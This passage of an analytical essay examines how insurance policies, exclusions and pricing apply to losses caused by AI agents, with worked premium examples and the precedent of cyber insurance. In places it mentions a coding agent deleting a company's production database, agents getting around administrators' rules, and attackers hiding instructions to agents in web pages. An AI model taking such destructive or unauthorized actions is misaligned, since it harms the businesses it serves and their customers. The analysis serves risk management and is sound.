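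Jeremy King, a lawyer who represents policyholders, argues that hacking cover doesn't necessarily require a human attacker (King and Fishkin, in *Insurance and the Evolving AI Landscape*). That seems right for a company attacked by someone else's AI. The argument helps much less when the company's own agent makes a mistake, because there has been no break-in.

Permission settings could affect this argument. If an administrator has forbidden agents to touch production data and an agent finds a way around the rule, the company can plausibly call the access unauthorized. If the developer chose bypass mode and supplied a login that could delete anything, the insurer can argue that the agent acted within its authority. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a policy may become less likely to cover a loss as a company gives its agents more autonomy. This gives companies a reason to restrict agents even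 if premiums don't depend on permission settings, but the incentive works only if someone at the company has read the policy's definitions.

General liability insurance is much less useful, and was never likely to pay much for errors by an agent that works only with files and databases. The standard US form doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property, so deleting it isn't "property damage". If a warehouse agent sent a robot into somebody's car, the damage to the car would qualify.

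In the earlier example of a $2 million loss, a company with both system-failure cover and tech E&O could recover nearly everything above its deductibles, if the limits were high enough. With tech E&O alone, it could recover at most the $400,000 it owed to customers. With only a cyber policy that pays only when there is an intruder, it might recover nothing.

### From silent cover to exclusions

The usual triggers don't mention AI, and until recently the policies often didn't either. Insurers could therefore end up paying for AI losses they had never considered when setting the price, which is known as silent cover. According to Trout and colleagues, silent cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. That can only be a rough estimate, because they also report that many insurers don't ask about AI and have no data on it.

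Insurers had the same problem with hacking about 20 years ago. They found that ordinary property and liability policies covered data breaches by default, so they excluded cyber losses from those policies and sold separate cyber insurance (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Lyons thinks they are now doing the same with AI, but faster.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes a description of them from Verisk, ISO's parent company. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising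 injury arising out of generative AI. CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage under separate policies for a company's products and finished work.

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. The full definition, quoted in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, specifically includes code. It clearly covers coding agents, but it also covers chatbots that only draft text. Trout and colleagues object that this combines two technologies with different risks, since an agent, unlike a simple chatbot, can act on its mistakes.

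The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and US courts often interpret that phrase broadly. Suppose an agent drafts a maintenance manual, an engineer approves it without noticing an error, and a machine later injures a customer. An insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI even though a person approved the text. An employer that requires human approval may therefore make its agents safer without regaining any coverage.

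For most office and coding agents, though, the ISO exclusions remove less coverage than they appear to, because the policy they amend probably wouldn't have paid for a deleted database anyway. They matter more to companies whose agents publish text or control physical equipment.

AI exclusions in tech errors-and-omissions (E&O) policies would hurt these companies more, because those policies are the most likely to pay their customers' claims. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for E&O, D&O and fiduciary policies. According to Policyholder Pulse, an insurance law blog, the exclusion applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, to alleged violations of AI laws, and to demands that the company investigate or monitor AI risks.

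Crawford's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) notes that Berkley's definition of AI begins with "any machine-based system". The definition isn't limited to systems that generate content, so a software company with this exclusion might lose cover for a customer's claim because a minor feature of its product used machine learning. The D&O version also excludes claims about what a company has said about AI, according to *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). That could remove cover for investors' claims that a company exaggerated its AI's abilities, which Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) says D&O or cyber policies might otherwise pay.

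The law firm Haynes Boone quotes an exclusion in another insurer's policy for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. The firm advises companies to negotiate, since insurers may agree to narrow such wording. A large company with a good broker has a reasonable chance of success, but a ten-person contractor probably has to accept the wording as written or find another insurer.

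### How often regulators approve exclusions, and how often insurers use them

State regulators have mostly let insurers add these exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report by The Information that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers had asked to exclude AI from general liability policies and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

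Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings, found that regulators had approved just over 41% of filings for generative AI exclusions in early 2026 and rejected fewer than 1%, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026). If the rest were still pending, regulators had approved at least 97% of the filings they had decided. Their reasons for rejecting filings included overly broad wording, missing definitions and conflicts with new state AI laws.

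An approved exclusion may never appear in a policy. Big “I”, a trade association for insurance agents, explains that insurers often file forms to keep their options open, then use them only for customers they consider risky. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in Insuraviews' data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after another policy reaches its limit. Crawford wrote in May that not all insurers had adopted AI exclusions. In August, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that she expected the increase in filings to lead to adoption soon.

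The approval rates therefore show only that insurers can exclude AI from many policies. PYMNTS cites an estimate that ISO forms underlie about 82% of US property and casualty policies, so these exclusions could apply very widely. But they are optional, and many of those policies don't have them.

### Why cyber insurers are mostly clarifying

Reuters reported in August 2026 that cyber insurers, by contrast, were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions. QBE's global head of cyber, Serene Davis, said that if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident, the policy still covers the losses. Greg Eskins of the insurance broker Marsh said that underwriters recognize they need to keep offering a product that covers such events.

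These people sell or arrange cyber insurance, so they have an interest in reassuring customers. Their account is still plausible, because a cyber policy that excluded every attack involving AI would soon be worth very little.

But these clarifications don't solve PocketOS's problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new wording confirms that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure. That doesn't help a company if its policy requires a security failure and the agent used a valid token. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that cyber policies will "absolutely" cover some losses caused by agents, but that cases with no attacker and no unauthorized login are harder.

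Coverage also depends on the kind of harm. Morgan Lewis considers an agent that a company has authorized to find and repair security flaws, but which exploits one, moves through the network and exposes sensitive data. The company can at least point to a data breach, which cyber policies commonly cover. An expensive purchasing mistake by the same agent would look more like a bad business decision. According to Reuters, some insurers may classify a costly decision as a non-cyber event if the agent was working as designed.

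An insurer that accepts a claim may still pay only part of it, because policies often have a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a policy with $5 million in cyber cover that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. In the $2 million example, the company's own costs and lost sales come to $1.6 million, so this sublimit would leave $1.1 million of them uninsured. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reports that insurers are moving to cap AI losses in cyber policies, so a policy that doesn't exclude AI may still leave a company to cover most of its losses.

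### Policies that name AI

Affirmative insurance explicitly covers AI losses. Trout and colleagues describe two forms: additions to an existing policy, often with a sublimit, and separate AI policies. PYMNTS reports that the separate policies had limits of $2 million to $50 million in mid-2026, and lists Munich Re, Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker among the sellers. Armilla developed its policy with the Lloyd's of London insurance market, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*.

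A $2 million limit could cover the whole loss in the example, but only if the policy covered that kind of loss. Reuters describes cover from Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL for underperforming models, false or misleading outputs, and infringement of intellectual property. Trout and colleagues also list leaked data and reputational harm among the losses that separate policies cover. A company worried about deletions should check that its policy names destroyed data and covers its own losses as well as customers' claims.

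A less obvious problem with performance cover is that it may not pay for a single disastrous mistake. Suppose a policy pays if an agent completes fewer than 99% of its actions correctly. An agent that gets 99,999 actions right and then deletes the customer database has still met that target, so the policy wouldn't pay. Performance guarantees suit a product that makes slightly too many small mistakes, but a company with a coding agent has more to fear from one very large one.

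Some newer insurers combine cover with checks on the agent. AIUC arranges insurance for agents certified under its own standard, including those of ElevenLabs. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million in October to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This is appealing because Harbor would lose money if its monitoring failed. But five $2 million claims would use up everything it raised, so its ability to pay depends on whether larger insurers share the losses.

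Reuters and Morgan Lewis both describe past claims data on autonomous AI as limited, so buyers have little claims history to judge these policies by. Trout and colleagues want US regulators to require insurers to report how many AI policies they have in force, how much premium they collect, and what share of it goes to claims. US regulators introduced similar reporting for cyber insurance. These figures would help companies tell which insurers pay claims and which usually deny them.

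Even a $50 million limit is too low for the largest companies, and Trout and colleagues expect the biggest deployments to need limits ten to a hundred times higher. They also describe current policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow. AIUC would benefit from a larger market, but several of the paper's other contributors work for established insurers and brokers, which could profit from selling larger policies if they thought the risk was manageable.

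### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurers keep coverage limits low partly because many of their customers use the same few AI models, so a single cause could produce losses at many insured firms at once. This accumulation risk matters even if the average loss stays the same.

An insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the losses are independent, it will have between about 80 and 120 claims in roughly 19 years out of 20, so it can usually make a profit by charging each company a little more than $10,000 a year.

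Now suppose that all the losses come from one shared fault, which has a 1% chance of occurring each year. The expected loss is still $100 million a year. But in most years the insurer pays nothing, and in the bad year it owes:

10,000 × $1 million = $10 billion

That is about a century of premiums, so if the fault occurs in the third year, the insurer goes bankrupt and most of its customers don't get paid. An Aon executive similarly told the Financial Times, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims caused by an error at one AI provider.

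A flawed update to a popular model could affect many companies at once. Trout and colleagues point to OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering to everyone who used it until OpenAI reversed the change. A similar update that made coding agents slightly more likely to delete data that looks old could cause accidents at thousands of companies in a week. A fault in a widely used application or cloud service could have the same effect, and one appeals court ruling could make many companies liable for conduct they had thought was lawful.

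The risk may be smaller than the example suggests. Model providers offer several model families that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a second provider ready, which helps during an outage but can't undo a deletion. Faults also tend not to last long, because companies update AI products so often. Trout and colleagues know of no vulnerability shared across AI systems that has yet caused a major loss.

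Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including false outputs and outages. This would protect insurers in the years with the largest losses, but a broad exclusion could remove most of what a company wants to insure, because nearly every mistake by an agent involves a bad output from its model. In the PocketOS case, Claude misinterpreted a task, the token had too many permissions, and the agent could also destroy the backups. If the insurer blamed the model, the company might have to argue that its own configuration caused the loss in order to be covered.

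Trout and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can settle such disputes without good logs. Morgan Lewis advises companies to keep records of an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, and of any human approvals. A narrower exclusion would be fairer, such as one that applies only when the same fault affects many companies at once. The insurer would still avoid the $10 billion year, and a company whose agent made an isolated mistake would be covered.

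The way a policy counts losses can matter as much as its exclusions. Suppose an agent makes the same mistake in 50 customers' accounts, each mistake costs $40,000, and the policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit for each loss. If the 50 mistakes count as one $2 million loss, the insurer pays $1 million. If they count as 50 separate losses, each is smaller than the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. After September 11, insurers disputed whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Policies could avoid some of these disputes by stating whether repeated errors from the same model or dataset count as one loss.

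### What exclusions do to an employer's incentives

An exclusion can make a company more careful, because the company has to pay for its own accidents. In the earlier example, the employer should forbid bypass mode because that mode saves $25 of work a day but adds $37.60 in expected losses.

If insurance paid $1.5 million of a $1.88 million accident, the employer would lose only $380,000, and its expected loss would fall to $7.60 a day. Allowing bypass mode would then be profitable, unless the insurer prohibited it or charged more for it. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the damage. An AI exclusion removes it by leaving the employer with the whole loss.

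This works only if the employer knows about the exclusion. If it wrongly believes it has $1.5 million of cover, it will allow bypass mode to save $25 a day while facing an expected loss of $37.60. It will supervise its agents as loosely as an insured company would, but it will have no insurance if one of them deletes the database.

Such mistakes seem likely. In November, Lucas (2026) warned insurance brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that most of their clients hadn't checked their policies for AI exclusions. Lucas, a trade journalist, didn't measure this, but the exclusions are easy to miss because they often arrive as an extra page in a renewal document that otherwise looks the same as last year's. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance also questions whether either the policyholder or the insurer can know which of the policyholder's automated systems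 meet an exclusion's definition of AI.

Silent cover can cause the opposite mistake. A company that reads about AI exclusions may assume it has no insurance and restrict its agents, even though its own policy would have paid. This is safer, but the company may give up useful work unnecessarily. In both cases, how cautious the company is depends on what it believes its policy covers, and it may not find out whether it is right until it makes a claim.

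Exclusions also do little to make a company careful about harm it can't afford to pay for. Losing cover for a client's $2 million loss changes very little for the contractor with $30,000 in assets, but the client may then recover almost nothing. A client can require the contractor to carry tech E&O, but the certificate of insurance usually lists the policy's limits and not its exclusions. The client has to ask for the policy itself to find out whether it covers the contractor's agents.

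## Whether insurers' prices and conditions restrain autonomy

An insurer could limit moral hazard by refusing to cover companies that allow bypass mode, or by charging them more. The last premise of the counterweight claim is that insurers do this, but there is little public evidence for it. Some insurers reportedly ask about human oversight, but nobody has shown that premiums depend on how often an agent needs approval. If insurers start pricing autonomy, they will probably reward backups, restricted logins and automated review before constant approvals.

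### What underwriters could ask

Trout and colleagues advise underwriters to ask how autonomous an agent is, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how much human oversight it receives. They also suggest asking how open-ended its work is, what it can access, whether the company can undo its changes, and who manages the risk. Trout's employer, AIUC, sells a certificate that would supply many of the answers, so AIUC would benefit if insurers asked for this much information.

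The most revealing item on their list is how often people override the agent. A company that requires approval for every command can truthfully say it has human oversight, even if its developers approve everything by reflex. A very low override rate should make an underwriter suspicious, though it could also mean the agent rarely does anything wrong. To tell the difference, the underwriter could ask whether the company tests its staff with fake dangerous commands, and how many they catch.

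Trout and colleagues also want whoever manages a company's AI risk to know practices such as the "rule of two", which says an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. This makes it harder for an attacker to steal data by hiding instructions to the agent in a web page. The rule wouldn't have saved the customer records in the earlier example, because an agent that reads only trusted company files can follow it and still delete the wrong table. An underwriter worried about accidents has to ask separately about permission to delete.

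Trout and colleagues want more questionnaires, but warn that companies often answer them incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose, and that the answers describe only one moment in the year. For example, if a company on Anthropic's Team plan had told its insurer in July 2026 that Claude Code sessions started with manual approval, that answer would have been out of date by mid-August unless an administrator had already set a default. The paper therefore recommends regular technical tests, with lower premiums for companies that give the testers deeper access.

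### What application forms ask

Insurers ask for much less in their publicly available application forms. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* describes a form on which Philadelphia Indemnity asks what percentage of revenue comes from AI software or services, and whether the business uses generative AI to produce original content. A company could give reassuring answers to both questions while its coding agents ran in bypass mode with access to every customer record.

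*AI Software*, an online application for technology companies that doesn't name its insurer, is more detailed. Its questions cover whether the applicant keeps separate backups and tests them, requires multi-factor authentication, relies on outside AI models, and lets customers deploy agents in its systems. None of the visible questions covers whether a person approves an agent's actions, but the numbering has gaps, so some questions may appear only after certain answers.

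Other forms may have become stricter. Security Frontier's *What Your Cyber Insurer Now Asks About AI* reports that insurers including AIG, Hiscox and AXA XL added AI sections to their 2026 renewal applications, with new questions about governance, data handling and human oversight. The law firm Fenwick also describes new questions at 2026 renewals and says some insurers have raised premiums or examined AI more closely. Both accounts are second-hand. A higher premium for using AI at all also wouldn't give a company a reason to choose a stricter permission mode.

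Kovrr, which sells tools for measuring cyber risk, lists the evidence that insurers reportedly want before they sell AI cover, including a documented way to stop an AI system, a named executive accountable for AI, and an inventory of where human review applies. Being able to stop a system could limit the harm when it goes wrong. But a company could meet the inventory requirement, as Kovrr words it, by recording that human review applies almost nowhere.

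Insurers still seem far from agreeing on prices or conditions for AI agents. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies did not mention AI and that the market had no clear standard. In November, the insurance broker Lockton warned that autonomous transactions could lead to different underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective, according to *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026). Lockton described this change only as a possibility, so insurers were probably not yet making it widely.

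Advice on reducing AI risk is easier to find than insurers' requirements. IT Brew (2025) lists ten controls, beginning with human oversight. Actuarial Post describes a report that offers underwriters example questions about generative AI. The report is from the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the businesses that underwrite insurance at Lloyd's of London. Neither source shows that an insurer has turned down a customer because of its answers to such questions.

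Underwriters may not think they need to be strict. In mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association collected 144 survey responses, 94% of them from underwriters. In 45% of the responses, the respondent rated clients' precautions as good enough to reduce AI risk to an acceptable level in most cases. Another 37% rated them as adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and 18% as inadequate.

Trout and colleagues cite only the 45% when they write that nearly half of underwriters think clients manage AI risk adequately. They contrast this with Deloitte's finding that one in five businesses has mature governance for agents. The contrast is larger if we include the 37%, since 82% of responses then called the precautions adequate in some sense. But the Lloyd's survey covered AI of every kind, including self-driving cars, whereas Deloitte asked about autonomous agents.

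The underwriters were also mostly guessing. Many found the questions difficult, and the association explained that insurers collect little data on clients' use of AI. The survey predates the PocketOS deletion, so opinions may have changed. Still, an underwriter who believes clients are already careful has little reason to offer them a discount for taking more care.

### When a wrong answer cancels the policy

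A question on an insurance application can restrain a company even if the answer doesn't affect the price. Law360 warns that an insurer could deny a claim or cancel the policy retroactively if the company answered a question about AI inaccurately. For example, if a company states that a person approves every change to production data, and a developer then uses bypass mode to delete that data, the insurer has an obvious reason to dispute the claim.

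This has happened with cyber insurance. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said that it used multi-factor authentication for important logins, but Travelers alleged that the company used it only to protect the firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation.

A similar question about agents would give employers another reason to enforce approvals through managed settings. But a lawyer who knows that developers ignore the approval policy might instead advise the company to promise less. Answering accurately that it lets developers choose would protect the company's insurance cover without making its agents any safer.

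### How autonomy could enter the price

Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula for the premium:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. Their product is the insurer's expected claims. The other factors adjust for the agent's design and safeguards, the customer's industry, and accumulation risk.

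For a hypothetical company with one developer, the calculation might look like this. The developer's agent takes 200 actions a day on 220 working days, or 44,000 a year. Each action has a 1 in 2.2 million chance of causing a $1 million loss, which adds up to about 2% a year. The company pays the first $100,000 of any loss as its deductible, so the insurer's expected claims are:

$900,000 × 1/2,200,000 × 44,000 = $18,000 a year

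Suppose the system and sector factors are both 1, the accumulation factor is 1.2, and the insurer keeps 28% of the premium for costs and profit. The premium is then $18,000 × 1.2 ÷ 0.72, or $30,000.

Autonomy can affect several of these numbers. An agent that runs all night takes more actions, which increases exposure. Better safeguards could lower the system factor from 1 to 0.75 and the premium to $22,500. A 25% discount is plausible, since Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering reviews.

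Insurers have few claims from which to judge how much a safeguard should change the premium, so Trout and colleagues suggest testing each agent and using its failure rate instead. That could work well for automated review, because an insurer can run the same reviewing model on thousands of dangerous commands. Human approvals are harder to price because the insurer would also have to test the developers, preferably when they are tired from answering many prompts.

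Insurers commonly estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue, which Trout and colleagues consider crude. Two companies with equal revenue could therefore pay similar premiums even if one uses an agent to summarize documents and the other runs a hundred agents overnight. Trout and colleagues would prefer insurers to use usage data from model providers, much as some car insurers track how people drive.

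### Pricing each task from the agent's actions

Xu and colleagues propose a more precise method, in which the insurer prices each task separately. The method uses the agent's trace, a record of every tool the agent called and every message it sent. Fixed rules sort the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money, and score each action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens in the task, and how clearly the agent caused it.

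Irreversibility multiplies the rest of the score, so an action that only reads data adds no risk however much data it reads. (This suits deletions better than leaks, because an agent that reads a secret may reveal it later.) The method combines the scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the expected claim. The premium is:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × average claim in the worst 5% of cases

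Here θ is a margin and λ sets how much the insurer charges for extreme losses. Suppose a task has an expected claim of $100 and an average claim of $1,500 in its worst 5% of cases. With θ at 20% and λ at 0.1, the premium is $120 + $150 = $270.

In a simulated market, this reduced the average pricing error to $569 per task, from $17,700 when all customers of a product were charged the same price. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial companies by as much as $55,000. The low-risk customers then left, which forced up the price for those who remained. The simulation used the researchers' own assumptions about losses, so these results show that the method can recover those assumptions, not that it would predict real claims as well.

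Xu and colleagues found in a simulation that accurate prices didn't make agents safer. Worst-case losses stayed the same until the insurer could also intervene before a dangerous action. They treat pricing only as a way to transfer losses, but in practice a company might change its settings to get a lower premium.

Under their rule, the insurer should require a review when it would reduce expected claims by at least as much as it costs. A 33-second review costs about 92 cents at $100 an hour. If it would stop half of all mistaken deletions, and each one would lead to a $900,000 claim, the review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistaken deletion is above about 1 in 490,000. A command that permanently deletes live records could easily carry a higher risk than that, but most of an agent's other actions wouldn't.

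Xu and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 records of real coding agents at work. The rule cut the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks by 72%, to $3,100, while sending 18.8% of tasks to review. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but sent 51.3% of tasks to review.

Xu and colleagues modeled the losses from the agents' real actions, using 31 public incidents to set the dollar amounts. An expert audit accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the rules but not the size of the losses, as they acknowledge. They also assume what share of losses an intervention prevents for each type of customer. If real reviewers miss most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the reduction could be far below 72%.

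The risk score is only moderately accurate. In a test on 5,000 coding tasks, it rated a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network did slightly better, at 68%, but the researchers preferred rules that a customer could inspect and dispute.

Even with perfect predictions, the rule would count only losses that the policy pays for. If a policy pays at most $50,000 for a $1 million accident, the rule treats the accident as a $50,000 loss and requires far fewer reviews. It also leaves out customers who are harmed but never claim. An insurer could therefore follow the rule exactly and still allow much more risk than the people affected would want.

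The proposal might restrain autonomy most through the limits it places on each agent's role. Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can price an agent only in a defined role, with fixed kinds of task and restricted permissions, because otherwise there are no comparable cases. A company that wanted this insurance would have to limit each agent's tasks and permissions, even if no person approved any of the agent's actions.

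### Whether a discount would pay for approvals

The company with one developer and a $30,000 premium could require approval for all 200 actions a day. At the earlier cost of $83 a day, that comes to about $18,300 over 220 working days. Suppose the approvals halve the chance of the $1 million loss, from 2% to 1%, and earn a 25% discount. The company saves:

- **Premium:** 25% × $30,000 = $7,500
- **Expected deductible:** (2% − 1%) × $100,000 = $1,000

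The total is $8,500, less than half of what the approvals cost. The company would need a discount of about 58% to break even. The insurer wouldn't want to offer that, because it would give up $17,300 in premium to save $9,000 in expected claims.

Even these numbers overstate the benefit of approvals. If the developer caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, approvals would prevent $2,720 of expected loss a year, and an insurer that knew this wouldn't offer a 25% discount. A company with ten developers would also have to pay for the time all ten spend on approvals.

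The table compares some cheaper controls. It assumes that each earns the same 25% discount, and that all except the backup halve the chance of the loss. The backup leaves the chance unchanged but reduces the loss from $1 million to $150,000. The costs of the login and the backup are guesses.

| Control | Cost per year | Saving without a discount | Saving with a 25% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 200 actions a day | $18,300 | $1,000 | $8,500 |
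| Approve five production actions a day | $1,000 | $1,000 | $8,500 |
| Read-only login | $500 | $1,000 | $8,500 |
| Tested backup the agent can't reach | $3,000 | $0 | $7,500 |

The read-only login pays for itself with or without a discount, as long as the agent seldom needs to change data. The five approvals roughly break even without a discount and are clearly worthwhile with one, but they can halve the risk only if nearly all of it comes from those five actions. Automated review would probably pay for itself too, because it takes almost none of the developer's time.

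An insurer's price can give the company a reason to have the backup. Without a discount, the backup saves the company nothing, because it pays the same $100,000 deductible whether the loss is $150,000 with the backup or $1 million without it. But the backup cuts the insurer's expected claims from $18,000 to $1,000 a year, so the insurer could offer a discount of more than 25% and still gain. That may be why *AI Software* asks about tested backups but doesn't visibly ask about approvals.

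Insurers that priced autonomy well might therefore do little to bring back permission prompts. They would encourage a company to limit the damage an agent can do, and would then have little reason to object if the agent ran all night.

### How insurance can loosen supervision

In the same example, a company with no insurance would gain $10,000 a year by halving the chance of the loss. Insurance at a fixed premium would reduce that gain to $1,000, creating moral hazard. A 25% discount would restore most of the incentive by raising the gain to $8,500.

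At present, premiums seldom seem to depend on an agent's permission settings, so other incentives have to keep insured companies careful. These include deductibles and the fear of losing customers or paying more at the next renewal. Insurers can also set low coverage limits, which leave the company with more of a large loss. None of these incentives requires the insurer to know anything about how the agent works.

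Some people in the industry expect insurance to accompany less human review. Phil Dawson of the AI insurer Armilla told TPI Media Group that the purpose of advanced AI is "to substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". Xu and colleagues similarly want insurance to do part of what human signoff does now, so that companies can review only the cases where the expected loss justifies it.

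Replacing some human approvals with insurance could be an improvement. If a company has a person approve every action mainly so that somebody is accountable, insurance is a better way to compensate people the company harms, and the reviewer can concentrate on a few dangerous actions. The change goes wrong when the company drops the reviews and the insurer requires nothing in their place.

Insurance can also increase the number of accidents by making companies more willing to use agents. According to IT Brew, more than 90% of respondents in a study by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, said they needed cover tailored to AI. Trout and colleagues hope that such cover will give companies the confidence to adopt agents. If an insurer's conditions halve each agent's risk of an accident, but its customers then run three times as many agents, total accidents rise by 50%. The extra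 work those agents do may be worth the additional accidents, but the insurance hasn't offset the preference for autonomy.

### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, since insurers have spent more than 20 years trying to price a fast-changing digital risk. The most favorable evidence comes from loss ratios, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims. Trout and colleagues report that, among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the quartile with the lowest loss ratios was consistently more than 20% below the market average. The gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged.

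They conclude that better insurers chose safer customers and made them safer still. This may be partly right, but a low loss ratio can have other causes. An insurer that collects $10 million and pays $4 million in claims has a loss ratio of 40%. If it raises its prices by a quarter and nothing else changes, the ratio falls to 32%, a 20% drop, even though the insurer has prevented no attacks. An insurer can also improve its ratio by turning away careless companies, which then buy cover elsewhere or go without.

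Each quartile contains only five insurers, so luck can affect the results. A few very large claims could put an insurer in the worst quartile for a year, and a surge in ransomware would make such claims more common. The gap could have widened in 2020 because good underwriting protected some insurers or because some were unlucky.

Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses, reported by the insurer Allianz. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured companies and by 250% across the economy. But companies that buy cyber insurance may have better security to begin with, and Allianz has a commercial interest in the result because it sells such insurance. A fairer test would compare similar companies before and after they bought insurance.

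Many scholars doubt that cyber insurers have improved security much. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on that record in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) and are also pessimistic about insurers' effect on AI safety. In earlier work with Daniel Woods, they found that lawyers often control the investigation after a breach and discourage written reports, because an opponent might use them in court. Insurers then learn less about which safeguards failed. The same could easily happen after an agent deletes a database.

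Pricing was often crude too. In 2019, Sasha Romanosky and three colleagues published a study of the pricing rules that cyber insurers had filed with US regulators. Many rules set a flat rate or adjusted it mainly for factors such as revenue and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones accounted for specific security controls. If insurance for AI agents develops the same way, permission settings may not affect most premiums for years.

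One reason to doubt cyber insurance is that criminals may demand ransoms more often, or larger ones, when they expect an insurer to pay. This doesn't apply to accidents, because an agent that mistakes live records for test data isn't trying to collect a ransom. Insurers could therefore do somewhat better with agents' mistakes than they did with hackers.

Multi-factor authentication is probably the best example of a safeguard that cyber insurers require. Many came to insist on it, but the pressure became widespread only after heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021. Trout and colleagues blame competition for the delay, because an insurer that demands more security risks losing business to one that doesn't. They want reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and oversight bodies to push for minimum requirements, so that strict insurers don't lose out.

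Multi-factor authentication also shows why requiring approval isn't enough. In 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in, sending the contractor repeated approval requests until the contractor accepted one. Multi-factor authentication still stops many attacks, but this version failed much as permission prompts do, because it relied on a person to reject every bad request.

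Medical malpractice insurance offers a more hopeful case. From the 1980s, US anesthesiologists studied insurers' closed malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted these practices, according to Trout and colleagues. Deaths from anesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better drugs and equipment must have helped too. But malpractice insurers had detailed claims, a clear list of safeguards and a discount large enough for doctors to notice, while insurers of AI agents have very few claims and no agreed list of safeguards.

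Insurance also restrains only companies that have cover for their agents, and its influence is limited to the losses it covers. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance pays for 28% of an insured company's losses in an average breach, and for between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy.

Small companies could benefit most from a demanding insurer, since they often have no administrator to set limits. But a careful inspection is expensive relative to the small premium such a company pays. Cyber insurers increasingly assess these companies with automated external scans, which can find a badly protected server in minutes. The scans can't detect whether a developer's laptop is running an agent in bypass mode. Insurers would need to get that information from the company or its vendor, and Trout and colleagues place data-sharing with model providers at a later stage of the market.
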